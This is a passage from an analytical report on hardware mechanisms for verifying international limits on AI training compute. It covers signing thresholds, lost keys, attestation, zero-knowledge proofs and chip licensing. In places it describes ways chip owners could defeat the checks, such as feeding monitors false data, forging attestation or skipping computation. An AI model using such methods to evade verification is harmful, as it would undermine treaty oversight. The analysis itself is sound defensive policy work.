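| 6 of 7 | 85.0% | 0.0006% | 85.3% | 0.037% |
| 7 of 7 | 47.8% | 0.00001% | 59.0% | 0.001% |

The bloc makes success slightly more likely when six signatures are required and much more likely when seven are, because fewer separate decisions have to go the right way. But it also makes false activation more likely under every rule in the table.

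A dormant capability may also face many attempts to activate it. If someone proposed an unjustified activation every month for ten years, and the states considered each proposal afresh, the chance of at least one false activation would be about 2% with independent states and 47% with the bloc. Shared mistakes could matter even more than alliances. If false evidence convinced all seven states in 1% of proposals, that alone would cause false activations at more than fifty times the per-proposal rate for independent states.

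The probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 are assumptions, and 0.9 may be too high for a decision that could halt a country's most valuable data centres. If each state had a 0.7 probability of consenting to a justified activation, at least five of the seven would consent only 65% of the time.

### Who holds the keys, and who can refuse

If activation requires signatures from five of seven states, any three can block it by refusing. In general, when *k* of *n* states must sign, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block activation. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which seems to be a slip, since if two of the seven refuse, the other five can still sign.

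They prefer a different arrangement for an agreement in which the chips enforce common rules. A small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would hold the keys, and all of them would have to sign each change. This protects each approver from rules that the others might write against it. But the approver least worried about AI then decides how strict the rules can be, and adding approvers makes this worse because the new ones may be even less worried. Agreement also takes longer. Smaller states could share one approver's seat, which would give them a reason to join.

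Aarne and Petrie's alternative is a vote that needs a majority or supermajority. States could have different numbers of votes, and a few multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote of their own. But if a state were too small to block a change on its own, the others could approve a rule that slows down the kind of chip it mostly uses, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto under either arrangement. They see a case for letting a supermajority overrule one state, because it could prevent that state from accumulating too much power. States might accept this if none of them knew which state would be overruled.

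The veto has a different effect when the monitor starts out dormant, because a refusal leaves it off. When a chip's rules lapse unless the approvers renew them, refusing to sign can stop the chip, so Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some fraction of the approvers extend the existing rules. Even then, if there were three approvers and an extension needed two, any two could extort the third by refusing to sign. A veto over a dormant monitor is less useful for extortion but more useful to a state that is breaking the agreement, which can keep the monitors off indefinitely without losing anything.

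Requiring two governments to agree has worked as a form of control before. In the late 1950s, Britain accepted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles that could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key, so neither government could launch them alone. A similar arrangement for AI monitors would require, for example, both the United States and China to sign. If each independently had a 90% chance of consenting when activation was warranted, warranted activations would succeed 81% of the time.

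A second key adds little protection if the same person can give orders to both keyholders. The two agents that held the Clipper chip's key components, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and a division of the Treasury, both belonged to the executive branch, which also employed the federal investigators who would request the keys. If each agent had a 10% chance of wrongly releasing its component, two independent agents would both do so 1% of the time, but two that followed the same instructions would both do so 10% of the time. The agents also relied on the investigators' certification that they had legal authority, and did not judge whether a wiretap was justified.

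Clipper also had a flaw that no choice of agents could have prevented. Each call carried an extra block of data that let investigators identify the right key, and the receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The call was still encrypted, but investigators could not use the agents' key components to decrypt it. Similarly, the number of states that must approve a monitor doesn't matter if the chip's owner can feed the monitor false data.

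The keyholders for the internet's domain name system, the directory that translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, are further apart. A security extension called DNSSEC lets computers check that answers from the directory are genuine, and it relies on one private key at the top of the system. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), using this key takes three of seven officers from separate organisations, none affiliated with the operator, its parent body ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the top-level file. (IANA is the name for the functions that manage the internet's central registries.)

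Governments would find such independence harder to arrange. Aarne and Petrie consider splitting a state's votes among several independent representatives, but expect the state to make them all vote the same way. Treating close allies as one keyholder when choosing *k* would be safer. If three of the seven states are close allies and the parties want activation to require at least four separate decisions, they need to require six signatures.

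### Different thresholds, and changes to the list

Some changes to a monitor are more serious than others, and Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a set range. In the running example, six states might have to sign new monitoring code, while four could move the training cap between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. The range needs a lower limit because otherwise four states could ban training by setting the cap to zero. DNSSEC already has two such thresholds. Three officers can activate the key for routine use, but rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of the seven people who hold shares of it.

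Switching a monitor off could have its own threshold. If activation and deactivation each take signatures from five of seven states, three states can keep the monitors running after the other four want to stop. The designers could instead let any three states switch them off, so that monitoring would continue only while at least five did not object. But three states that wanted to cheat could then end the monitoring first.

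Aarne and Petrie also describe a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest version makes updates voluntary, so owners install only those that give them more options. A ratchet doesn't suit a monitor that starts switched off, because activating it adds a restriction. It could work for rules that start strict, for example after a serious accident.

An update can also change the list of signers and the number required, so a "five of seven" rule lets any five of the current seven states replace it with any other arrangement. For example, they could sign a harmless-looking update that removes the other two from the list or reduces *k* to one.

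A higher threshold for changes to the list would help, as long as the device can distinguish those changes from ordinary ones. This is easy if the list is in a separate file that ordinary updates cannot change. It is much harder if an update can replace the program that reads the list, because five states could leave the list alone and install a program that does not use it. Changes to the program that reads the list would then have to meet the higher threshold too, or the program would have to be in memory that nobody can rewrite. If every state had to approve changes to the list, however, a state that lost its key could never receive a new one, because the change would require a signature from the lost key.

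Aarne and Petrie consider a fallback that would make it less dangerous for a state to be outvoted. Each device would have a permanent set of basic rules allowing, for example, any computation on a small enough cluster. A state that objected to new rules could return its chips to the basic ones. Aarne and Petrie think this fallback would be very hard to build into early devices, and that major states would still object to losing the ability to do advanced AI research.

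### When keyholders can't sign

Designers of nuclear weapons call the conflict between the two errors the "always/never" dilemma. A weapon must always work when the legitimate authority orders its use and never work otherwise. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe. The troops had the weapons and a higher authority had the codes, so neither could use the weapons alone.

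Military commanders worried that a missing code could stop a legitimate launch. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the US Strategic Air Command kept the launch-enabling code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 to prevent this. The US Air Force denied it in 2014, so the story is weak evidence. Britain's decision to do without such a lock is better established. The crew of a British Trident submarine can launch without a code from shore, because the missiles are meant to remain usable after an attack has destroyed the government.

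The IACR made the opposite choice in its 2025 election. Members voted online using Helios, which encrypts votes. Three trustees each held a private key, and decrypting the result required all three keys, so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. One trustee lost his key, and nobody could read the result. As heise online's *WTF* observed, the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much bigger risk than being unable to decrypt the result.

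According to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, the association reran the election from 21 November to 20 December, replaced the trustee and changed the rule so that two of the three trustees were enough. Commenters on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. The change was probably still worth that risk. The failure delayed the association by about a month, but states that need to activate monitoring in a crisis might not be able to wait that long.

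Lost keys are a particular danger for a capability that may wait years for its first use. If each of seven keyholders had a 5% chance of losing its key in that time, the chance that activation would become impossible would be 30% under a rule requiring all seven keys, but 0.4% under a rule requiring any five. Losing one or two keys under the five-key rule would still make activation less likely. In the running example, losing two means that all five remaining states have to sign, which lowers the chance of success from 97.4% to 59%. IANA guards against unnoticed losses with a yearly inventory, in which everyone who holds a share for rebuilding the backup key must prove that they still have it.

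Activation can also be delayed when the keyholders are willing and their keys work. DNSSEC's officers or their substitutes meet about every three months to sign the keys for the next quarter. The operator stores the signing device in one safe and the smart cards that activate it in another, in deposit boxes that the officers' keys open. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, a lock failed during maintenance and one of the safes would not open. Davies (2020) said in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* that ICANN might have to move the ceremony to its duplicate facility in Virginia. One of the officers recalled in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) that a locksmith expected to need a few hours but took two days. Three officers were able to stay, and they held the ceremony on the evening of 15 February.

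The delay did no harm because the officers sign well in advance. The agreement in the running example allows less time. A training run on all 100,000 chips passes the cap in eleven and a half days, but IANA's policy only requires the operator to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. States could avoid the travel by signing electronically, but they would also have to agree that the conditions for activation had been met, which DNSSEC's officers never have to do.

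The pandemic made travel impossible two months later. According to Domain Incite, DNSSEC checks would have started to fail in July without new signatures. At the April ceremony, ICANN staff replaced the outside officers and produced signatures covering nine months instead of three, as The Register (2020) had reported they would. The operator stores signatures made this far ahead until they are needed. States could prepare for a crisis in the same way by signing an activation early and leaving it with a trusted institution, but that institution could then switch on the monitors by itself.

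The operator can also proceed without the officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) directs staff who can't reach the officers in time to drill open the deposit boxes and film themselves doing it. The cards inside all have the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA has published in its policy, so the PIN adds no protection. If staff can't get to either facility, they can create a temporary key elsewhere. The three-of-seven rule therefore binds the operator only as long as it follows its own procedures, although the filming would make a violation hard to hide.

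A flexHEG would check the signatures inside the chip, so nobody could make up for lost keys by forcing open a lock. Its designers could include an emergency key that works without the other signatures, but whoever held it could activate every monitor without anyone else's agreement. If there were no emergency key and activation required five of seven keys, losing three would leave the monitors off until somebody replaced the hardware.

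## Proving compliance while revealing little

If enough states sign, the chips in the running example start counting operations. Each state then has to convince its rivals that no training run on its chips exceeds 10^26 operations, and will want to reveal as little else as possible. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies may also fear for their trade secrets. Minimal disclosure means revealing only the fact the rule requires, such as "below the limit", and withholding the data behind it.

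### One round of remote attestation

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an internet specification from the RFC Editor, calls the device that reports on itself the attester and its signed statement the evidence. A verifier examines the evidence, and a relying party acts on the verifier's conclusion. In the running example, each accelerator would be an attester, a joint inspectorate could be the verifier, and the seven states would be the relying parties.

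The verifier begins by sending the device a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The device has to include this number in its answer, so its owner can't record a good answer and replay it after changing the software.

Next comes the measurement. As the device starts up, each program hashes the next one before handing over to it. The device combines the hashes in a protected register by the rule

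r_new = H(r_old, h)

where *h* is the hash of the latest program and H is the hash function. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on every program the device loaded and on their order. The device signs this value together with the challenge. On Nvidia's H100, according to Ansari, the manufacturer fuses the keys behind this process onto the chip.

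The verifier checks the signature, uses the manufacturer's certificate to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the measurement with a reference value, which is what approved software would produce. *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2024) mentions manufacturers, distributors and device owners as possible suppliers of reference values. In an agreement between rivals, whoever supplies these values decides which software passes, so the keyholders who sign the monitoring rules should probably sign the reference values too.

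If everything matches, the verifier learns that a device with that key had loaded that software when it responded. The check doesn't show anyone what the chip was working on, but each chip has its own key, so the verifier also learns which chip responded and could track it over the years. The owner learns when the verifier asked, and the relying parties need to learn only whether the check succeeded.

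Research in 2025 showed that someone with physical access to commercial hardware can undermine its attestation. Every data-centre owner has that access. If an owner could forge attestation statements without leaving visible traces, even a rule requiring only that tampering leave such traces would fail.

### From the device to its work

Approved firmware can carry out either a weather forecast or a forbidden training run. To attest to its work, a device therefore also has to record which program it ran, on what data and with what result, for example by signing a hash of each along with the number of operations. The record has to match what the chip did, which a flexHEG would check by recalculating a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne expect the list of steps a flexHEG must recognise to be manageable because accelerators perform only a few kinds of operation, mostly arithmetic on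 large tables of numbers.

Proving compliance while revealing little is still a research problem. Baker and colleagues describe it as an unsolved problem to establish which code, model and data a chip is using when its owner tries to obscure them, even if the verifier trusts the underlying system software. Ansari repeats an earlier judgement that confidential computing can't yet support detailed checks of a workload unless the checker sees the customer's code or data.

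The records also have to cover all the chips, because one chip's records cannot show what another chip did in secret. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking the declared uses of chips from showing that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a partial solution called compute accounting, in which a data centre has enough of its declared jobs verified to show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

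The 100,000 chips in the example provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If verified jobs account for 90% of these, the other 7.2 million chip-hours could supply about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, well under the cap of 10^26. After four months, however, the unexplained chip-hours would be enough to reach the cap, and an owner could have spread one forbidden run over the whole period. To keep the unexplained part below the cap for a year, verified jobs would have to account for about 97% of chip-hours. An owner who declared 4% of the work too sensitive to verify would therefore leave enough unexplained for a violation. A method of limiting disclosure is useful here only if owners will accept it for almost all their work.

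### Location from signal delay

A verifier can check where a chip is without learning anything about its work. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds shows that the chip is within 150*t* kilometres of the server. A round trip of four milliseconds puts it within 600 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is probably within 400 kilometres, but a cautious verifier would use the larger figure.

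An owner can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't speed it up, so a fast reply can prove that the chip is near an approved place. A slow reply proves very little, because it could come from a smuggled chip or a congested network. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the chip's private key the main security problem, since a thief could answer from the approved place while the chip was somewhere else.

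Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough, and that setting up and maintaining them would cost less than $1 million over several years. He rates the software version as near-term, meaning it needs engineering but no fundamental research, while a version with strong tamper protection needs more research. One landmark reveals only a general region, but the circles around several landmarks may overlap in quite a small area. An owner who wants to keep a site secret should insist that the verifier use no more landmarks than it needs to settle the question.

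### Counting operations across many chips

A large training run spreads its operations over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If each chip added the totals it received to its own, some work would be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and returns its result with a total of 3,000. If A adds this total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips have performed only 3,000 operations.

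Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design avoids this by keeping a separate entry for every chip. Each device starts with its counter at zero and generates a new random identity. Whenever it sends data to another chip, it puts its whole list of identities and counts at the front. The receiving device adds any entries it lacks and keeps the higher count for those it already has. In the example, A's list ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. An entry takes 28 bytes, so a list covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that accelerators exchange anyway. If a chip starts sending a result before it has finished calculating, its device adds an allowance for the remaining operations and stops the transmission if the chip exceeds it.

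The devices could get their local counts from the chip's performance counters, the program code or power use. The result is the number of operations that *could* have influenced a piece of data. This number can be too high because it includes unrelated work that a chip did earlier in the same session. It can also be too low because it may miss work whose results the chip never sent on, such as failed attempts to generate training examples.

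When data leaves the cluster, the device signs a certificate. The certificate could state only that the total is below the cap, but in Petrie and Aarne's design it contains the detailed list, which shows how many chips took part and how much work each did. They include the list so that someone can later combine several pieces of data without counting shared work twice.

Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations, makes two versions of it with another 10^25 operations each, and merges them. From the full lists, the verifier can calculate that the merged model took 8 × 10^25 operations, which is under the cap. If the certificates gave only totals, each version would come to 7 × 10^25, and a verifier who had to assume that the versions shared no training would add them to get 1.4 × 10^26 and raise a false alarm. If the certificates showed only that each version took less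 than 10^26, the verifier would know only that the merged model took less than 2 × 10^26.

Approved devices could instead keep the lists encrypted among themselves, merge them and release only a final yes or no. This would disclose as little as possible, but nobody outside could check the addition, so trust in the result would depend entirely on the security of the devices.

Ansari considers the H100's existing counters the weakest basis for on-chip counting against a determined adversary, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. Another proposal would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance of operations. The blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, so fitting them on the chip is a smaller problem than making them hard to bypass.

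### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require the verifier to trust the chip. The prover first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes secret data without revealing it. The data might be a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The prover then proves that a particular calculation on the committed data gives a particular result. The verifier can check the proof on an ordinary computer and learns nothing else about the data.

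In outline, the prover turns the calculation into a large set of equations and commits to every intermediate value. The verifier then tests random combinations of the equations. Many of these tests work because two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If a cheating prover's polynomial has degree 1,000 and the verifier picks one of 2^124 points at random, the prover's chance of passing is at most 1,000/2^124, or about one in 2 × 10^34. Random masks hide the secret values during the test.

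The best measured results are for inference (running a finished model). In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves which model produced an answer. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving software, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) was about 19 megabytes and took 17 seconds to check without a GPU.

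Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve takes about nine seconds for the same number, though the two tests may have used different hardware. It can't yet handle texts longer than 1,024 tokens, and it hides the model's weights but not its architecture.

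Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that proofs for models of about 30 billion parameters took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The baseline was Sable's own software, not a standard serving system, so the figure isn't directly comparable with FlashProve's. Sable can prove an answer of up to 16,384 tokens, including the random choices made in generating it, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg intends them for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

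Proofs of training are much harder because every step also involves working backwards through the model and updating its weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites Baker and colleagues' estimate that conventional methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion.

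*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports proving times for fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts a finished model. Each step took about 17 to 31 seconds to prove, depending on the size of a small trainable addition to the model. At 17 seconds each, 10,000 steps would take almost two days to prove one after another. A laptop could check the combined proof in 0.13 seconds.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to make proofs about a full training run practical by proving only a random sample of its steps. Before the run, the developer would commit to the data, the starting weights and the procedure. During the run, it would publish hashes of intermediate results while network taps independently recorded the traffic between machines. An auditor would then pick steps at random, and the developer would have to prove that they followed from the commitments and matched the recorded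 traffic.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2–10% to the developer's training costs, mostly because the chips would have to produce exactly the same result every time. Nobody has measured the added cost on a full training run, and the estimate excludes the cost of the proofs. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models like Llama 4 Maverick, which use only part of the network for each token. The researchers list thirteen open problems and think a deployable proof of concept could be ready in about three years.

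*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove a model's test score without proving how the model was trained. The developer commits to the finished model before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves the model's score. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the prototype took 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers. This method could show that a model passed a safety test, but it wouldn't help to verify a cap on training, because the score doesn't measure how many operations the training used. Even a perfect proof about one training run wouldn't rule out another run by the developer elsewhere.

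### Information barriers

A nuclear disarmament inspector may have to confirm that an object is a warhead, but detailed radiation measurements could reveal how it was built. An information barrier puts the detector and a simple computer inside a sealed box. The computer compares the raw measurements with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. From 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on criteria such as whether the object contains plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeds an agreed minimum. Britain and Norway later built a barrier together. Governments have demonstrated such systems, but no treaty has yet relied on one to confirm warheads.

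The warhead's owner may suspect that the box contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector may suspect a hidden switch that turns the light green. One remedy is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take apart. But as described earlier, there is no accepted way to prove that electronics contain no hidden flaw.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without recording its secret design. Suppose neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would add 300 counts to one detector. The owner secretly preloads that detector with 700, and preloads each of the others so that it would also reach 1,000. If the object being inspected is genuine, the inspector sees 1,000 on every detector, give or take statistical noise of about 32. To discourage the owner from preloading false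 values, the inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use on the object and which on a warhead already known to be genuine. If the object is a fake, some counts will differ clearly from 1,000. But the pattern of differences also reveals something about the design, so accidentally misaligning a genuine warhead could give away part of the secret.

The closest equivalent for AI is a small computer cluster that both sides have secured. The developer would load its code and data, and the cluster would repeat part of the declared work and release only the verdict. Baker and colleagues say states still need to build such clusters, and Scher and Thiergart call them a tall order. A breach would also be worse than with a simple counter, because the cluster has to hold the developer's code and data.

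| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Maturity | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Timed, signed replies | A region that contains the chip | Software version near-term | Under $1 million over several years |
| On-device counting | Operation counts from every chip | Yes or no, or a detailed list | Needs research | Secure hardware on every chip |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Committed weights, data and intermediate values | A proof of one stated result | Prototypes for inference and fine-tuning; a design for full training | About 70 to 95 times ordinary inference; 2–10% of training cost (estimated), plus the proofs |
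| Information barrier | Raw measurements, or a copy of the work | A light or a short verdict | Demonstrated for warheads; AI version still to be built | Equipment that both sides have to design, inspect and guard |

### Small answers add up

A single yes or no reveals little, but a verifier who can choose each question after hearing the last answer can soon work out the figure behind them. Suppose a run took 4 × 10^25 operations, and the verifier knows only that the figure is between 10^24 and 10^27. The verifier first asks whether the run exceeded 3.2 × 10^25, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale, and the answer is yes. The next halfway point is 1.8 × 10^26, and the answer is no. The third is 7.5 × 10^25, and the answer is no again. The highest possible value was a thousand times the lowest at the start, and is now only 2.4 times the lowest. After *q* questions, this ratio is

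1000^(1/2^q)

Ten yes-or-no questions can narrow a thousandfold range to a factor of 1000^(1/1024), or 1.0068. The answers therefore locate the figure to within 0.7%, although the rule required disclosing only whether the run exceeded 10^26.

The best defence is to fix the questions in advance. If the verifier can ask only about the cap, every compliant developer gives the same answer, so the verifier learns only that they comply. Fixing the questions still helps a lot if the agreement needs ten thresholds. These divide the range into eleven parts, so the answers reveal at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5, bits of information, while ten freely chosen questions can reveal ten bits. With the thresholds spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the verifier would know the figure to within a factor of 1.9.

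Fixed questions don't limit what verifiers learn if the verifiers can change the rule. In the earlier example, four of the seven states could move the cap anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27, and each move would amount to a new question about the runs in progress. The states could prevent this by applying a new cap only to runs that start after the change, but they would then have to let existing runs finish under the old one.

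A single limit on the number of questions has to cover all the verifiers together. If each of the seven states could choose one question and they shared their answers, they could locate the figure to within 5.5%. The device has to enforce the limit itself, because its owner can't tell whether verifiers are sharing answers. Some cryptographic systems already need such a limit. Solberg calculates that a company using Sable for a closed model would reveal the weights after about 20,000 proofs. With FlashProve, the provider has to repeat the setup after about 16 million requests.

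Asking the same yes-or-no question repeatedly can reveal a figure, because the timing of the change in the answer carries information. Suppose developers must notify the inspectorate when a run passes 10^26 operations, and the inspectorate asks every day whether it has. With all 100,000 chips in use, the answer changes from no to yes between the eleventh and twelfth days. If the inspectorate knows when the run began, it can calculate the cluster's average speed to within about 9%. Asking monthly would reveal much less, but a notification could then arrive almost a month late.

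An outsider can also learn something from how long a reply takes or from its absence. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time FlashProve takes to produce a proof could leak information about the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that whether a provider can produce a proof may depend on hidden values inside the model, so repeated failures can also reveal information. Devices should therefore send fixed-length replies at set times, and the agreement should specify in advance what the verifier may conclude if no reply arrives.

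Finally, the agreement could allow questions only about a whole training run or a whole company. Otherwise, a verifier who learns the total for ten data centres and then for nine of them can work out the figure for the tenth by subtraction. Yes-or-no answers make this take more questions but don't prevent it.

### When the verifier can't look closer

These limits also apply to an honest verifier who sees something suspicious. Suppose an inspectorate uses power draw and other coarse signals to sort 1,000 large jobs a year, ten of which are forbidden training runs. If it misclassifies 5% of the forbidden runs and 5% of the other jobs, it would flag on average 9.5 forbidden runs and 49.5 innocent jobs. About five in six alarms would be false, and the inspectorate could not tell which ones from the alarms alone.

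The 5% is an assumption based on the classifiers described earlier. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training. Scher and Thiergart expect such classification to be difficult against a state that disguises its work. They think it could become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code, because the verifier could then learn what each kind of job looks like from outside. They argue that more access can often make up for missing technology.

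Exact proofs can also fail honest users. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's developers tested 192 ordinary replies from the model against the whole-number version that FlashProve can prove. Because ordinary chips round their results, none of the replies matched that version's top choice at every token. A strict verifier would have rejected all of them, although nobody had cheated.

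A verifier can tolerate small differences between results, but this also makes cheating easier. Song's system accepts results within the rounding error of real hardware and checks only a sample of the computation. At its default settings, a provider could skip almost half of the computation on every answer and still get a valid proof. Reducing the share that could be skipped to 10% would take 2,073 samples instead of 315, and each proof would require about 6.6 times as much work.

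A yes or no answer also hides patterns that would make an inspector suspicious. If a company reported five runs of 9.9 × 10^25 operations each, an inspector would probably want to know why they all stopped just below the cap, but five answers of "below" would not show this. Ansari lists several ways to make a model more capable than the operations in its final run suggest, including training it on the outputs of a larger model, enlarging it after the first stage of training, and letting it compute for longer when it answers. A correct count for each run would not reveal any of these, but details of how the runs were related might.

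States could restrict what the chips can do, so that a verifier needs less data about what they did. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would be enough for answering users' queries but not for training a large model across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, so the restriction may become less effective.

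Disclosure could also happen in stages. The verifier would normally receive only a yes or no. An alarm would entitle it to the detailed list of operations for that job, then to a partial repeat of the work in a trusted cluster, and finally to an inspection. If a second check also had a 5% error rate, and its errors were independent of the first check's errors, it would reduce the 59 alarms to about nine forbidden runs and two or three permitted jobs. The errors might not be independent, though, because someone trying to cheat who knew about both checks would design a disguise to pass both.

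Under such a scheme, a verifier who wanted a company's secrets would have a reason to raise false alarms, so the owners would want a limit on second checks. If the agreement allowed 20 second checks a year, 39 of the 59 alarms would remain unexplained, and on average about six of those would have been caused by forbidden training runs.

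## Expiry dates in law and in hardware

Chip owners might accept monitoring more readily if they knew when it would end. A sunset clause ends a legal power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, and engineers can give the software on a chip an expiry date too. But the two dates are separate, because a chip can read a clock and check a signature but can't detect whether a parliament has renewed a law.

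### Three dates that may not match

In the running example, the seven states' authority to monitor would come from a treaty and the national laws that implement it. The chips hold a file of monitoring rules and a list of the keys that can change those rules. If the states chose enforcement, the chips also need an operating licence to keep running. The authority, the rules and keys, and the licence can each expire at a different time.

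Suppose the treaty runs for two years and the rule file has no end date. The day after the treaty lapses, the chips keep counting and reporting. The states no longer have a right to the reports, but they can still get them until five states sign a file that switches the monitoring off.

If the licences run out while the treaty is still in force, the chips stop working, although nobody has decided that they should. If the keys expire before the rules, the chips keep following rules that nobody can change or withdraw, because they accept only files signed with keys on their list. Fixing this could require new hardware.

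The states could avoid most of these problems by giving every rule file an end date no later than the treaty's, and by keeping the keys valid for longer than any file signed with them. They would also need a legal duty to delete old reports, because an expiry date on a chip has no effect on data that has already left it.

### How a chip runs out of time

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the most detailed licensing design for existing chips. A licence is a small signed file that identifies one chip and contains a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. When the chip starts up, it checks that the licence is for that chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key. It then records the licence number, adds the allowance to a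 meter and counts down as it runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles. At an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second, the licence would last about 7.7 days, so a 90-day licence would need about 1.2 × 10^16 cycles. Petrie estimated that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version would take six months. In 2026, Ansari still classed enforcement built into the hardware itself as early-stage research.

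A cycle counter measures use rather than elapsed time, so an owner could leave chips idle and use the saved allowance after the states had stopped issuing licences. Owners could also stockpile unused licence files. Petrie proposes that regulators demand attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. A secure clock would avoid the problem because licences would expire on a set date even if the chip were idle, but the clock needs constant power and protection from an owner who wants to set it back.

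The chip also has to record which licences it has used, in memory its owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests tiny fuses that burn only once, but guesses that existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses could accept weekly licences for just under two years.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a later design that doesn't need this record. Each of the thousands of small security blocks on a chip generates a random number, and the authority signs a licence valid only for that number, so an owner can't reuse an old licence. But the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After a power cut, a data centre would need fresh licences for all its chips before it could resume. If someone had destroyed every copy of the authority's key by then, the chips would never run again.

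Petrie recommends keeping backup keys in several places and making licences last for days, so that operators have time to repair a broken connection or bring licences in on a storage device. Longer licences would not help after a power cut, because it erases the remaining allowance.

Licences can also force owners to install new rules. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, each licence sets the lowest version of the rules that the chip may run, so an owner who skips an update can't use the chip once the next licence takes effect. Aarne and Petrie would put the expiry date in the update itself. They suggest lifetimes of about a month for the first versions, in which developers are likely to find bugs, and longer ones once the firmware is stable. If AI development became very fast, the lifetimes might have to shrink again.

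### A new rule can take 90 days to arrive

With 90-day licences, an owner who renews just before the states issue a new rule can ignore it for up to 90 days. In that time, the 100,000 chips in the example could perform 7.8 × 10^26 operations, almost eight times the cap. A forbidden run takes eleven and a half days, so licences would have to be shorter than that to stop an owner from completing one.

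Shorter licences need more renewals, and each renewal can fail. Five years of 90-day licences take about 20 renewals. If each renewal needs five of seven signatures and succeeds independently 97.4% of the time, as calculated earlier, the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.974^20, or about 59%. Ten-day licences would take about 183 renewals, and the probability that all succeed would be less than 1%.

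| Signatures needed to renew | All renewals succeed, 90-day licences | All renewals succeed, 10-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 | 59% | Less than 1% |
| 4 of 7 | 95% | 61% |
| 3 of 7 | 99.6% | 97% |

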